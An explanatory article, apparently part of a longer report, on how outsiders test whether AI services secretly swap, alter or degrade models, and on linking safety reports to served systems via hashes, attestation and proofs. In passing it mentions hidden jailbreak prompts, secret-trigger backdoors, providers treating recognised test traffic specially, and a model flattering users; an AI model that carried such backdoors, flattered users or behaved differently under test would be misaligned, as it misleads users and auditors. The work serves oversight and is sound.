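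A model's answers vary at random, so one odd answer is little evidence that the model has been changed or swapped. Testers compare distributions, meaning the probability a model gives to each possible answer. They can't see a whole distribution, but they can sample it by sending prompts many times. They collect one sample from the service and another from a reference, which may be a trusted copy of the model or the same service at an earlier date. Then they test whether the samples differ by more than chance would explain.

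### How many answers a test needs

Suppose a model gives answer A to a certain prompt 70% of the time, and a cheaper model gives it 60% of the time. A tester accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when nothing has changed (the significance level) and wants an 80% chance of detecting a complete swap (the test's power). The number of answers needed from each side is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

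where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates, and 7.85 follows from the chosen risks of error. For 70% and 60%, this comes to about 350 answers per side.

If the provider swaps only a tenth of its traffic, A appears in 0.9 × 70% + 0.1 × 60% = 69% of the answers. The gap shrinks from 10 percentage points to 1, so the tester needs almost a hundred times as many answers, about 33,000 per side. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) criticises tests that use a fixed number of requests, because the tester can't know in advance whether that number is enough to detect a given share of swapped traffic. Much of the research has gone into getting more information from each request.

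### Model Equality Testing

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared whole texts instead of counting one answer. With the numbers from their main experiments, the test can run like this:

1. The tester picks 25 prompts, each a short piece of a Wikipedia article that the model has to continue.
2. The tester runs a trusted copy of the model and collects 250 continuations of up to 50 tokens, about ten per prompt. This is the reference sample.
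3. The tester collects 250 continuations from the service, with the same settings.
4. A program computes a distance between the two samples. It takes pairs of continuations of the same prompt and counts the positions at which both have the same token. It does this for pairs within each sample and for mixed pairs, with one continuation from each.
5. The program shuffles all the continuations into two random groups and computes the distance again, many times over. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a distance as large as the real one, the tester concludes that the service differs from the reference.

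For example, suppose two continuations from the reference agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, and so do two from the service, but mixed pairs, with one continuation from each, agree at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − 2 × 9 = 6. If the service were running the same model as the reference, mixed pairs would also agree at about 12 positions, and the distance would be close to zero.

In simulations, this test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized models and models with a watermark (a hidden pattern that marks text as machine-written). It also usually detected fine-tuning, even when Gao and colleagues had trained the model on computer code and tested it on Wikipedia. This fits evidence from GPT-4o that training a model for one purpose also changes its other behaviour.

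In summer 2024, the team tested 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one model as offered by one host) run by nine companies. All served Llama models, whose weights Meta had published. Eleven endpoints differed from Meta's weights at both of the precisions the team treated as normal. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's weights as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a different model. Together AI passed every test, although it was one of only two hosts that disclosed changes that could affect the answers. Liang is a co-founder of Together AI, as disclosed in the paper. The results are out of date because hosts have since changed their software and models many times, but they showed that an outsider could run such an audit for less than a dollar.

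### Ranking one answer among a hundred

A test that sends the same unusual prompt ten times is easy for a host to recognise. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send each prompt only once and take their prompts from real conversations with ChatGPT. For each of 100 prompts, they collect one answer from the service and generate 100 with their own copy of the model. They then score how unusual each answer's words are by finding each token's rank in their copy's list of likely next tokens and averaging the logarithms of these ranks.

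If the service runs the same model, its answer to each prompt is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 100 reference answers. Over 100 prompts, about ten of its answers should fall into each tenth of the ranking. If far too many rank among the most unusual, the service is probably running something else.

Zhu and colleagues simulated hosts that swapped anywhere from none to all of their traffic. The table gives the chance of detection, averaged over all these shares:

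| What the host secretly used | Rank-based test | Model Equality Testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4-bit version of Gemma | 39.2% | 21.4% |
| 4-bit version of Llama | 64.2% | 62.5% |
| 4-bit version of Mistral | 58.6% | 50.0% |
| 8-bit versions of the same three | 4.9–13.2% | 4.3–15.8% |
| Hidden jailbreak prompt | 85.8–89.5% | 75.3–81.6% |

Both tests mostly fail to detect the 8-bit versions. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate raises an alarm 5% of the time when the host has changed nothing.

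The two tests disagreed sharply about one live service, the version of Mistral hosted by Hugging Face. Model Equality Testing flagged it in every trial, while the rank-based test flagged it in fewer than a fifth. The host left out the blank space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one place. Model Equality Testing compares texts position by position, so it found almost no agreement. When the researchers put the space back, it flagged the service only 21% of the time.

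### Watching a service every hour

Anyone who wants to know when a service changed has to test it repeatedly, which requires a much cheaper method. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) uses the log probabilities of tokens, which some services return with each answer. The tester sends the single letter "x", requests one token, and records the log probabilities of the most likely tokens.

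Suppose the probability of the token "Hello" falls from 41% one week to 38% the next. By the formula above, a tester who sees only text would need about 4,200 answers from each week to detect this reliably. A tester who sees the probabilities can detect the change from a few responses, provided it is larger than their normal fluctuation. Because the rounding effects that Thinking Machines Lab described cause such fluctuation, Chauvin and colleagues average several responses from each period and test the difference by shuffling, as in Model Equality Testing.

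To compare methods, they built a benchmark called TinyChange. It consists of 290 altered versions of five small open-weight models. Some versions had between 1 and 512 steps of extra training, some had part of their weights deleted, and some had random noise added to their weights. The score below is the chance that a method rates a changed model as more suspicious than an unchanged one, so 0.5 is guesswork:

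| Method | Score on TinyChange | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The method's lead over the algebra questions is within the margin of error, but it costs far less. For most kinds of change, it could detect even the smallest alteration, such as a single step of training.

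The team then monitored 189 commercial endpoints every hour for more than four months. An hourly test at the 5% level would produce around 440 false alarms a year for each endpoint, so they set a far stricter threshold. They still found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, which customers might have expected to be the most stable. They found none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. When they asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius declined to give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. Outsiders can't tell how many of the 37 were real without the providers' records.

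The main obstacle is that most services don't return probabilities. Only 23% of the endpoints that responded on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, returned them. A provider can also make the method more expensive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, so a tester could no longer pay for just one.

### Prompts on the borderline

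A newer method from the same group needs only text. At temperature zero, a service normally begins its answer to a given prompt with the same token every time. For some prompts, however, two tokens are so nearly tied that rounding decides the outcome, and the service switches between them. A tiny change to the model's weights is enough to break the tie, after which the service always gives the same token. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) call prompts with such near-ties border inputs in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. They prove that as the temperature approaches zero, small changes to the weights become extremely easy to detect with border inputs and almost impossible to detect with other prompts.

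The tester finds border inputs by sending many very short prompts three times each and keeping those that get more than one answer. The tester then records 50 answers to each of five border inputs and later checks each input with three new requests. If two tokens are exactly tied, an unchanged service gives three identical answers a quarter of the time, so checking only one input would cause many false alarms. All five inputs would each get three identical answers by chance only about once in 1,000 checks.

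On a larger version of TinyChange, this method scored 0.9, at a cost of $2.20 for a year of hourly checks. Model Equality Testing, adapted to temperature zero, scored 0.88 at a cost of $67. Chauvin and colleagues found border inputs on 78% of 131 fairly cheap commercial endpoints. They had earlier monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of these changes. On January 29, 2026, the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. Two other changes may have been similar replacements of a DeepSeek model.

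The method failed on two endpoints that hide the model's reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token the model writes. It also can't work as designed on GPT-6 Astra, because its temperature is fixed.

### Honest hosts also differ

A host can serve the advertised weights and still fail a comparison. Hosts choose their own temperature, penalise repeated words, add default system prompts and run different software, often without documenting it. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, sent 100 prompts to several hosts and to their own copies of the same models, always taking the most probable token. The hosts' answers never matched the team's exactly.

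Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, therefore check whether a service fits any of 16 to 19 legitimate setups for running a model. They collect 200 answers and score each one by how improbable it is under the claimed model, compared with that model's typical answers. A score of 3 means three standard deviations more improbable than expected. They then find the temperature at which the scores average zero. Differences between honest hosts tend to shift all the scores together, so this step cancels most of them. But if a host sends a few requests to another model, the answers to those requests can still stand out. The test counts the answers that score above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than an honest host would likely produce under any of the legitimate setups. For short answers from Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, the limit is 7 out of 200.

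On 26 endpoints that the researchers considered honest, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. To measure detection, they mixed in real answers from other models. The table gives the results for short answers when a host sells Qwen3.8-27B:

| Model that answers the swapped requests | 5% swapped | 10% swapped | 25% swapped | 10% swapped, 400 requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version | 9% | 33% | 73% | 62% |
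| Qwen3.8-Flash, a smaller relative | 29% | 83% | 100% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another company | 76% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A few hundred requests can be enough for this test, compared with 33,000 in the earlier example, because it looks for individual answers that the claimed model would hardly ever write. The advantage disappears when the substitute writes much like the original. With longer answers and a copy of Qwen3.6-27B on its developer's own platform, the test detected at most 7% of swaps, even with 400 requests.

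Allowing for honest differences makes small swaps harder to detect. If the allowance had left out settings that penalise repetition, the test would have wrongly flagged the Qwen developer's own service 27% of the time. With the full range of settings, Mei and colleagues report that both Model Equality Testing and the rank-based test lost all power to detect a 10% swap with 200 requests. This result calls for some caution because they adapted these rival methods themselves, but Cai and colleagues had already found a similar weakness. When a compressed model supplied 20% of the answers, Model Equality Testing flagged the service no more often than it would have flagged an honest one.

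Someone also has to decide which settings count as legitimate. API-TAIL accepts some compressed versions of the weights, and hosts that used a 4-bit format passed the test when answers were short. A customer who cares about precision would want those hosts to fail. The test also flagged one host that openly added its own system prompt, in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones.

### Closed models have no reference copy

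The rank-based test and API-TAIL both require testers to run the claimed model themselves, which no customer can do with GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Asking the model what it is, as the head of ChatGPT once recommended, doesn't help much. In experiments by Cai and colleagues, models could identify at most their family and maker. They gave their correct size or precision less than 5% of the time, and a system prompt telling them they were Llama often changed their answer.

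For a customer without a reference copy, the simplest substitute is to save the service's answers today and compare them with its answers to the same prompts in three months. This would reveal a later change, but not a limit that was there from the beginning, such as the one on Fable 5.2's research skills.

Customers who buy through a reseller can compare its service with the maker's official one. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined unofficial resellers, which they call shadow APIs, and found 17 used in 187 research papers. They tested 24 endpoints from three resellers with fingerprinting, which compares a service's answers to selected questions with those of known models. Eleven matched the wrong model. For example, the GPT-5 sold by two resellers looked more like GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model.

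To test how reliable such results are, the team built six services, three honest and three dishonest. Fingerprinting wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time and missed a dishonest one 5% of the time. The corresponding error rates for Model Equality Testing were 4.7% and 18.7%. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) describes a similar approach, with fingerprints for 16 models, including Claude and GPT models. All such fingerprints depend on the official service, so they can't show whether OpenAI or Anthropic has changed it.

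*Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (Zhang, Zhang and Liu, 2026) presents SWAP, a method for checking whether a reseller delivers the reasoning effort a customer has paid for. It needs no reference because it compares the service with itself. The tester sends the same puzzle twice, once at high effort and once at low effort, in random order. If the reseller secretly treats both requests alike, each answer is equally likely to be the better one. The probability that the high-effort answer wins seven times in a row is then (1/2)⁷, or about 0.8%.

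A betting scheme lets the tester stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. The tester starts with one unit of imaginary money and repeatedly bets part of it on the high-effort answer winning. If the service treats the two requests equally, the bets make no money on average, and the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 5%. The service gets a certificate if the total reaches 20 units, and seven straight wins are enough to get there.

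The other tests pass a service unless they find a difference, but SWAP certifies a service only if there is enough evidence that it is honest. A weak test therefore certifies almost no one under SWAP, instead of letting almost everyone through. In a trial with a reseller that the researchers had built, SWAP certified every honest service and 3.7% of those that had cut reasoning effort. The researchers then tested seven commercial resellers, and six failed for at least one model. Of 89 audits, 69 ended in a certificate, 9 pointed to less reasoning than the customer had paid for, and 11 pointed to more. Resellers can also cheat customers who pay by the token by using more reasoning than they requested. One reseller that did this charged about five times as much for a low-effort request as a reseller that followed the setting.

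SWAP worked for 20 of the 27 models that Tong Zhang and colleagues tried, but not for GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2. Astra solved the hardest version of every puzzle type at low effort, so extra reasoning had little room to improve its results. For Fable 5.2, the researchers found only one problem on which low and high effort gave different results, and they expected a single audit to cost more than $10. The method would also be of limited use against a company that quietly reduces its own high setting, as users suspected OpenAI of doing with GPT-5.6 Sol, because the service would still get its certificate if high effort beat low effort clearly enough.

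### Reading the result

A detected change may be harmless. Hugging Face's missing space had no effect on the quality of the answers. One of the 37 suspected changes that Chauvin and colleagues found left the probabilities the same and seemed to affect only how the service displayed tokens. Across Llama hosts, Gao and colleagues found only a moderate link between a service's distance from another version of the model and the difference in their accuracy on programming tasks. The tests would raise the same alarm for an update that corrects dangerous medical errors as for one that introduces them.

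A service can also pass an identity test and still perform much worse than the official one. Fingerprinting correctly identified Gemini 2.5 Flash at all three resellers that Yage Zhang and colleagues examined. Yet the model got about 37% of medical exam questions right there, against 84% on Google's official service. The researchers could not establish the cause.

A test can detect only changes that affect the answers to its prompts. A test that asks the model to continue Wikipedia articles would never have triggered Fable 5's hidden safeguard, and one that sends single prompts would have missed the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning. When Anthropic began misrouting Sonnet 4 requests, a test with 200 requests would have received only one or two bad answers. A provider could also recognise test requests and treat them better than other customers' requests. Cryptographic proof of which model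 produced an answer would help detect swaps, but it requires the provider's cooperation.

For a hospital, the cheap methods are most useful as an alarm. If its contract allows such tests, it could check the service every hour and, when a check detects a change, repeat its own questions about medicines and compare each answer with the earlier one. The hospital would still need to ask those questions at the start, even if the checks never detect a change, because an unchanged service will keep making any mistakes it made on the first day.

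## Linking a published safety report to the model being served

A hospital's hourly checks can show that a service has changed since last month, but not whether it is the system the company tested before release. Large AI companies usually publish their test results in a system card or model card, which regulators, customers and researchers treat as evidence about the service. That is reasonable only if there is a chain of custody, a checkable link from the model the company tested to the model it serves.

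### What nine companies publish

Abraham and Bucknall looked for this link at nine companies that sell access to their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Their Silent Updates Scorecard has 29 questions on topics such as version names, changelogs, retirement policies and safety tests. They put four more questions to seven hosts, including Amazon, Microsoft and Together AI.

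One author answered all the questions from public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access, and recorded more than 270 pieces of evidence. The other author checked whether the evidence supported each score but didn't score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often a second rater would have disagreed. Where all nine companies got a zero, both authors searched for counterexamples before accepting the score.

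The average score was 16.4 out of 37, with Meta lowest at 8 and OpenAI highest at 23. Cohere's 22 is slightly better than OpenAI's score as a percentage, because Cohere has no consumer chatbot and two questions didn't apply to it. Meta's result may partly reflect what the rater couldn't see, since its API was behind a waiting list for some of the study. The totals also mix very different things. A company can earn points for a long notice period before it retires a model, which has no bearing on whether its safety results apply to anything. The individual answers are more useful:

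| What the company does | Companies, out of 9 |
| --- | --- |
| Gives its models dated or otherwise versioned names | 9 |
| Publishes safety results as numbers | 7 |
| Compares safety results between versions | 6 |
| Lists which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Names the exact snapshot it tested | 1 |
| Ties its usage policy to particular versions | 0 |
| Lets outsiders confirm that the served system is the tested one | 0 |

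Most of these companies evidently do test their models. The two that publish no safety numbers are Mistral and DeepSeek.

Anthropic does name the snapshot it tested, stating in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it tested the final released version. But some of the card's figures for dangerous abilities are the highest that any of several internal versions reached, including versions without safeguards. These figures are a sensible upper limit, because if the most dangerous version stays below a threshold, the released one probably does too, but they don't describe the model that customers use.

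The zero in the last row depends on a strict reading of the question. In their scoring notes, Abraham and Bucknall ask whether an outsider can use public information to connect the model in the API to a particular published evaluation. Opus 4.7 arguably passes as the question is worded, since its name is fixed and the card describes the release. But they gave Anthropic a zero because customers can't verify that the weights, system prompt and classifiers behind the name are the ones in the card, a stricter test that all nine companies fail.

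The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a broader survey led by Stanford University researchers, also covers topics such as training data, computing power and a model's effects on society. Its average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, although the researchers had changed some questions and added companies. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney came last with 14. In the Scorecard, xAI shares fifth place out of nine. A company can be secretive about how it trained a model and still name each version clearly. Both surveys mostly reward companies for publishing information, and an outsider may have no way to check whether it is true.

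### Following the chain for GPT-5

Abraham and Bucknall use GPT-5 as an example because OpenAI documented it so thoroughly. Suppose a hospital wants to know whether the published safety results apply to the GPT-5 it is using:

1. The hospital opens the system card, where OpenAI reports results for gpt-5-main and gpt-5-thinking. These are names for kinds of model, and OpenAI can release several versions of each.
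2. It sends a request to the API and pins the snapshot gpt-5-2025-08-07. OpenAI doesn't state in the card which snapshot it tested. The date matches GPT-5's launch, so this one is a reasonable guess.
3. If the guess is right, the hospital still has only OpenAI's word that this snapshot wrote the answer. The model name in an API response is a piece of text that the company's server adds.
4. It looks for the rules that applied to the tested model. OpenAI's usage policies cover the whole service, so the hospital can't tell which edition went with which version.
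5. It considers repeating the tests. OpenAI's terms may discourage this, and OpenAI will shut the snapshot down on December 11, 2026, although some developers may be able to pay for dedicated capacity after that.

The chain first breaks at the second step, which the company could fix by adding one line to the system card. The third step is much harder to fix, because the company can't prove that its statements are accurate by publishing more of them.

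Someone who uses GPT-5 in ChatGPT has even less information for matching a safety report to the model they are using. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August 15 and October 3, 2025 versions of GPT-5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model. In conversations with people who showed signs of delusion, psychosis or mania, the share of answers that complied with OpenAI's policies rose from 27.3% to 92.6%. In conversations about emotional dependence on the chatbot, it rose from 50.7% to 97.6%. OpenAI chose difficult cases for these tests, so the percentages don't represent compliance rates in ordinary use. Accuracy on a quiz of short factual questions fell from 46% to 44%.

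OpenAI published these results on October 27, more than three weeks after releasing the new version. Until then, anyone reading the original card saw results for an older model. The addendum is more helpful than most such documents because it dates both versions, but its labels, gpt-5-aug-15 and gpt-5-oct-3, don't match any of the GPT-5 snapshots on OpenAI's retirement list.

### Two models called GPT-5.6 Sol

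On August 6, 2026, OpenAI updated GPT-5.6 Sol for ordinary chats but left the older version in Codex and ChatGPT Work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for the update, labels the two versions "July" and "August" because they needed separate safety results. The API doesn't use these labels. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Sol* page for developers lists only one snapshot, gpt-5.6-sol, without a month or date. It is presumably the July version, since OpenAI announced the August one only for chat.

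A hospital that looks up the model's medical results will find two sets of numbers, one in the August card and one in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on July 9:

| Test, adjusted for the length of the answers | GPT-5.6 Sol, July | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | 57.0 | 55.0 |
| HealthBench Hard | 33.1 | 31.4 |
| HealthBench Professional, for clinicians' tasks | 60.5 | 54.0 |

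The August version may not be worse at medicine. OpenAI ran its August safety tests at the lowest reasoning settings and compared the medical results with those of other fast models, which suggests it used low settings there too. To apply either column, the hospital would need to know which version it has and how much reasoning that version does.

Some results in the August card come from neither version. OpenAI ran the hacking tests on "near-final, representative checkpoints", meaning copies saved shortly before training ended. It says it added no training meant to improve hacking skills after that. This is reassuring but not conclusive, because training for one purpose can change a model in other ways, as the experiments with insecure code showed. OpenAI skipped the tests of whether the August model could speed up AI research, saying its abilities were similar to those of the July model.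 It also skipped one biology test whose result could not have changed the overall verdict. These choices are reasonable for an update, but they mean that part of the safety case for one version rests on results from another.

OpenAI also runs its tests for forbidden content without the filters that protect the live service. On difficult conversations about sexual content, the August version followed policy 91.4% of the time, compared with 97.0% for the model it replaced. OpenAI relies on an additional filter to keep graphic material from users, so the service may be safer than the score suggests as long as the filter works. The score in the card would stay the same if OpenAI later loosened the filter.

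Even results for an older model can change from one card to the next. OpenAI warns in both GPT-5.6 cards that its comparison figures come from recent versions of earlier models and may differ from those published at launch. The August card lists three versions of GPT-5.5 Instant, which scored 83.6% (the first version), 98.9% (the May update) and 97.0% (the June update) on sexual content. A quoted score for GPT-5.5 Instant is therefore ambiguous unless it names the version.

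Dates in model names used to help readers match a safety report to the model being served. In OpenAI's list of models for developers, GPT-5.5 has a dated form, gpt-5.5-2026-04-23, but the names shown for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 have no date. A name without a date can still refer to one fixed version, as Anthropic's newer names do, but a date makes it easy for a customer to see that two results come from different versions.

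The opposite extreme is deepseek-chat, an alias that DeepSeek pointed to ten different releases over nineteen months. A tester could work out which release they had tested only if they had also recorded the date, which they could check against DeepSeek's published release history. Even then, they would have no safety figures from DeepSeek to compare with their result.

Hosting companies add further versions of a model. Microsoft's Azure service filters content by default when it serves GPT-5, and OpenAI's API doesn't apply that filter. A customer who reads that a developer has retired a model may also still be using it through a hosting company. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its API in April 2026, but Amazon listed it for another 143 days. Cohere withdrew one of its models in September 2025, and Amazon kept serving it until August 2026.

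### Terms that discourage testing

Outsiders who can't link a safety report to the model being served can test the service themselves, if its terms allow it. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine companies whose terms restrict benchmarking or might discourage it. Only Cohere's terms mention benchmarking directly, and they ban using the service for "any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against competing products, which a cautious lawyer could read as covering some tests.

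The Scorecard treats both kinds of clause alike, which makes the problem look more uniform than it is. A university laboratory that tests commercial models and also trains its own has more reason to worry than a hospital that checks answers about medicines and is not building a rival to ChatGPT. Together AI also prohibits "competitive analysis or benchmarking" in its terms, even though it is the only one of the seven hosts that discloses the numerical precision at which it runs each model.

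In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under a clause on competing products. Abraham and Bucknall cite press reports that benchmarking was among the reasons, but Anthropic told WIRED at the time that OpenAI could keep using the API for benchmarking and safety evaluations. The episode shows that a company will enforce such a clause against a competitor, but it is much weaker evidence that independent testers are at risk. Many of them have published results about these companies' services without apparent trouble.

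Legal uncertainty can still deter a careful institution from testing AI services. Abraham and Bucknall propose a safe harbour, a rule that would protect people who test these services in good faith for research, auditing or public oversight. To qualify for protection, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial aim and notify the company within a set period. Notifying the company after the test would be better, since a company that knows about a test in advance can give the testers' requests special treatment.

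### Grok's published instructions

Companies can also publish more of the system itself. xAI has published parts of Grok, its chatbot on the social network X, but without a way to check that those parts are the ones in use.

On May 14, 2025, Grok began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked about baseball and other unrelated subjects. xAI said the next day that someone had changed the bot's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. on May 14, without authorisation or the usual review. The company did not name the person. It promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review, to have staff monitor the bot around the clock, and to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub.

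On July 8, Grok praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". The May reform let outsiders read the published prompt, and they found a recently added instruction not to shy away from politically incorrect claims that were well substantiated. xAI removed the line the same day. Four days later, the company said the cause was instead an update to other software, which for 16 hours had added old instructions to the model's input. These included a statement that Grok was not afraid to offend politically correct people and instructions to match the tone of the posts it was answering. xAI said the underlying language model was not at fault.

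If this account is right, the text on GitHub was only part of Grok's instructions that day, and nobody could have discovered this from GitHub. Outsiders can't confirm the account either. The line they found may have contributed to the outburst or been harmless. Publication did let them see one risky instruction and its date, which was impossible before May. To show that the published instructions were complete, xAI would have needed a technical link between the published text and the running system, covering both the prompt file and the software that assembles the prompt.

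### Hashes

The simplest such link is a hash, a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. A SHA-256 hash, the most common kind, has 64 characters whatever the file's size. The same file always gives the same hash, and even the smallest change to the file gives a completely different one. The hash of "hello" starts with 2cf24dba, while that of "Hello" starts with 185f8db3. In practice, nobody can find two files with the same hash or reconstruct a model's weights from their hash. A company could therefore publish the hash of its weights in a system card without revealing the weights.

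Replicate, a hosting company, identifies each version of a model by a hash and lets customers keep using old versions. Abraham and Bucknall found no other company that offers as strong a link between a safety report and the model being served. They conclude that a tester who records the hash can later verify that Replicate is serving an identical copy.

A person who has two files can prove they are the same by comparing their hashes. Replicate's customers don't have the files in the server's memory, so they must trust that the hash Replicate gives them belongs to the software that answered. The hash still makes Replicate's promise exact enough that an inspector with access to the servers could prove if it had been broken. DeepSeek, by contrast, can change which model the name deepseek-chat refers to without breaking any promise.

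A hash also covers only the files that went into it. The hash of Claude's weights would have stayed the same during the faults of August 2025, because the errors were in the serving software. To be useful for a safety report, the hashes would have to cover the system prompt, filters, router and sampling code as well, and the company would have to publish new ones whenever it changed any of these.

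### Attestation and public logs

With attestation, the customer no longer has to take the operator's word for which software is running. A chip in the server computes the hash of the software as it starts, then signs the result with a secret key built into the hardware. Apple uses this for Private Cloud Compute, the service that handles AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. In outline, it works like this:

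1. Apple enters the hash of each version of the server software in a public log. The log is built so that nobody can delete or alter an old entry without leaving evidence.
2. When a server starts, its hardware measures the software and signs the measurement.
3. Before an iPhone sends a request, it checks the signature and looks for the measurement in the log.
4. If both are in order, the phone encrypts the request so that only servers that passed the check can read it.
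5. Researchers can download the software that Apple publishes, compute its hash and examine what it does. Apple offers rewards of up to $1 million for serious flaws.

Apple could still replace the software, but iPhones would not use a version that was missing from the log. Each change therefore leaves a public record, though the entry by itself shows only that something changed.

Apple built this system mainly to show that its servers don't keep people's data. OpenAI or Anthropic could use the same method to show which weights, prompt and filters produced an answer. They probably wouldn't publish all of that software for researchers, but an auditor could examine it in private, run the safety tests and sign the hash. Customers' computers could then connect only to servers running software with that hash. Customers would be relying on the auditor for the tests and on the chip to identify the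 software.

Attestation takes little computing power. When the company Phala Network measured Nvidia's H100 chips in 2024, the protected mode slowed most typical language-model requests by less than 7%. The bigger problem is that customers have to trust the chip's maker and trust that its keys have stayed secret. Apple both makes the chips and runs the service, so a user who suspects Apple itself gets less assurance than one who worries about a rogue employee or an intruder.

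Physical attacks are a particular concern because the company being checked keeps the servers in its own building. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix described an attack called TEE.fail. With equipment costing less than $1,000, they read the data passing between processor and memory on Intel and AMD servers and extracted keys used for attestation. Someone with such a key can sign a false statement about the software on a machine. A large AI company would take a serious legal risk by doing this to its own customers, but a small reseller that secretly swaps models might worry less about that risk.

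### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof removes the need to trust the chip. The company publishes a commitment to its weights, which works much like a hash. With each answer, it can supply a proof that the committed weights, applied to this prompt, produce this output. The customer can check the proof without learning the weights.

It may seem that the only way to check a computation is to repeat it, but there are shortcuts. Most of a language model's work consists of multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices. Suppose a company claims that A × B = C, where each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. Doing the multiplication in the ordinary way takes about 69 billion multiplications of single numbers. A checker can instead pick a random list r of 4,096 zeros and ones, and test whether

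A × (B × r) = C × r.

This takes about 50 million multiplications. If C is wrong, each test has at least a one-in-two chance of catching the error, so the chance of missing it in 20 tests with fresh random lists is less than one in a million. The method, known as Freivalds' algorithm, requires the checker to see all three matrices, so it can't keep a model's weights secret. Zero-knowledge systems combine similar random checks with cryptography that hides the weights.

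Producing the proof takes much longer than checking it. In *zkLLM* (2024), Sun, Li and Zhang took up to 15 minutes to prove one run of a model with 13 billion weights, and a customer could then check the proof within seconds. In 2025 the company Polyhedra reported 150 seconds per token for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 on a single processor core. At that speed, a 500-token answer would take about 21 hours to prove. More hardware shortens the wait, but the leading commercial models are almost certainly much larger than either of these.

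A company could commit to each answer when it sends it, and prove only those that customers later pick at random. If it had secretly used another model for 1% of its answers, 300 random challenges would have about a 95% chance of exposing it. The company would have to be able to reproduce each answer exactly, but on most services the batch size can change the rounding. Proof systems also usually replace the model's ordinary arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, so the company would have to serve the version it can prove, or show that the difference doesn't matter.

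Customers who rely on such a proof must still trust that the cryptography is sound and the proving software has no bugs. A valid proof shows that the answer came from the committed weights, but someone with access to the tested model has to confirm that those are the weights tested for the safety report. If the proof leaves out the system prompt, the company could add instructions like Grok's without invalidating it.

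### A verified model can still behave badly

If OpenAI had used all three methods in April 2025, it would have confirmed that ChatGPT's users were getting exactly the GPT-4o it had approved, but the model would still have flattered them. Attestation would also have certified the server software that sometimes dropped Claude's most probable word, because Anthropic had installed it on purpose, unaware of the bug. Proof of which system is running lets people apply a test result to the right system, so the value of that proof depends on how good the test is.

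Good tests of the right model can also disagree. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, the August version of GPT-5.6 Sol followed policy in 90.1% of its answers, a statistically significant drop from 96.7% for the model it replaced. But when OpenAI tried the new model on real users, it saw no increase in bad answers about self-harm. OpenAI knew exactly which model it had tested and still couldn't explain the discrepancy. It released the model and said it would investigate.

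OpenAI is trying to bring its tests closer to real use. For the July version of Sol, it took past ChatGPT conversations, replaced the last answer with one from the new model and had software grade the results. It used the grades to predict that forbidden sexual content would rise from 0.05% to 0.07% of answers and that bad answers about mental health would fall from 0.03% to 0.02%. When it applied the same method to the older GPT-5.5, the predicted rates were typically within a factor of 1.2 of the real ones. It couldn't check the forecasts it had already published for GPT-5.5, because it had since changed the method. Outsiders can't check any of these forecasts, even if they can identify the model, because only OpenAI has the conversations.

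## What inspectors with inside access can find

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that black-box access alone is not enough to audit an AI system rigorously. As far as the public knew at the time, outside auditors of the leading companies' models mostly just sent prompts and read the answers. Researchers have since tested the argument by hiding unwanted behaviours in models and letting auditors look for them. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began arranging for outside inspectors to work in their offices.

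An AI system has far too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all. Testers have to guess which prompts matter, and they tend to miss failures that only an unusual input sets off, such as a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a secret trigger. A company that knows the test questions can also correct the system's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault. Auditors who have the model's weights can calculate which inputs are likely to break it, study its internal activity, and retrain it a little to see whether it has dangerous skills that it doesn't normally show. With the training records, they can trace a problem to its source in the data.

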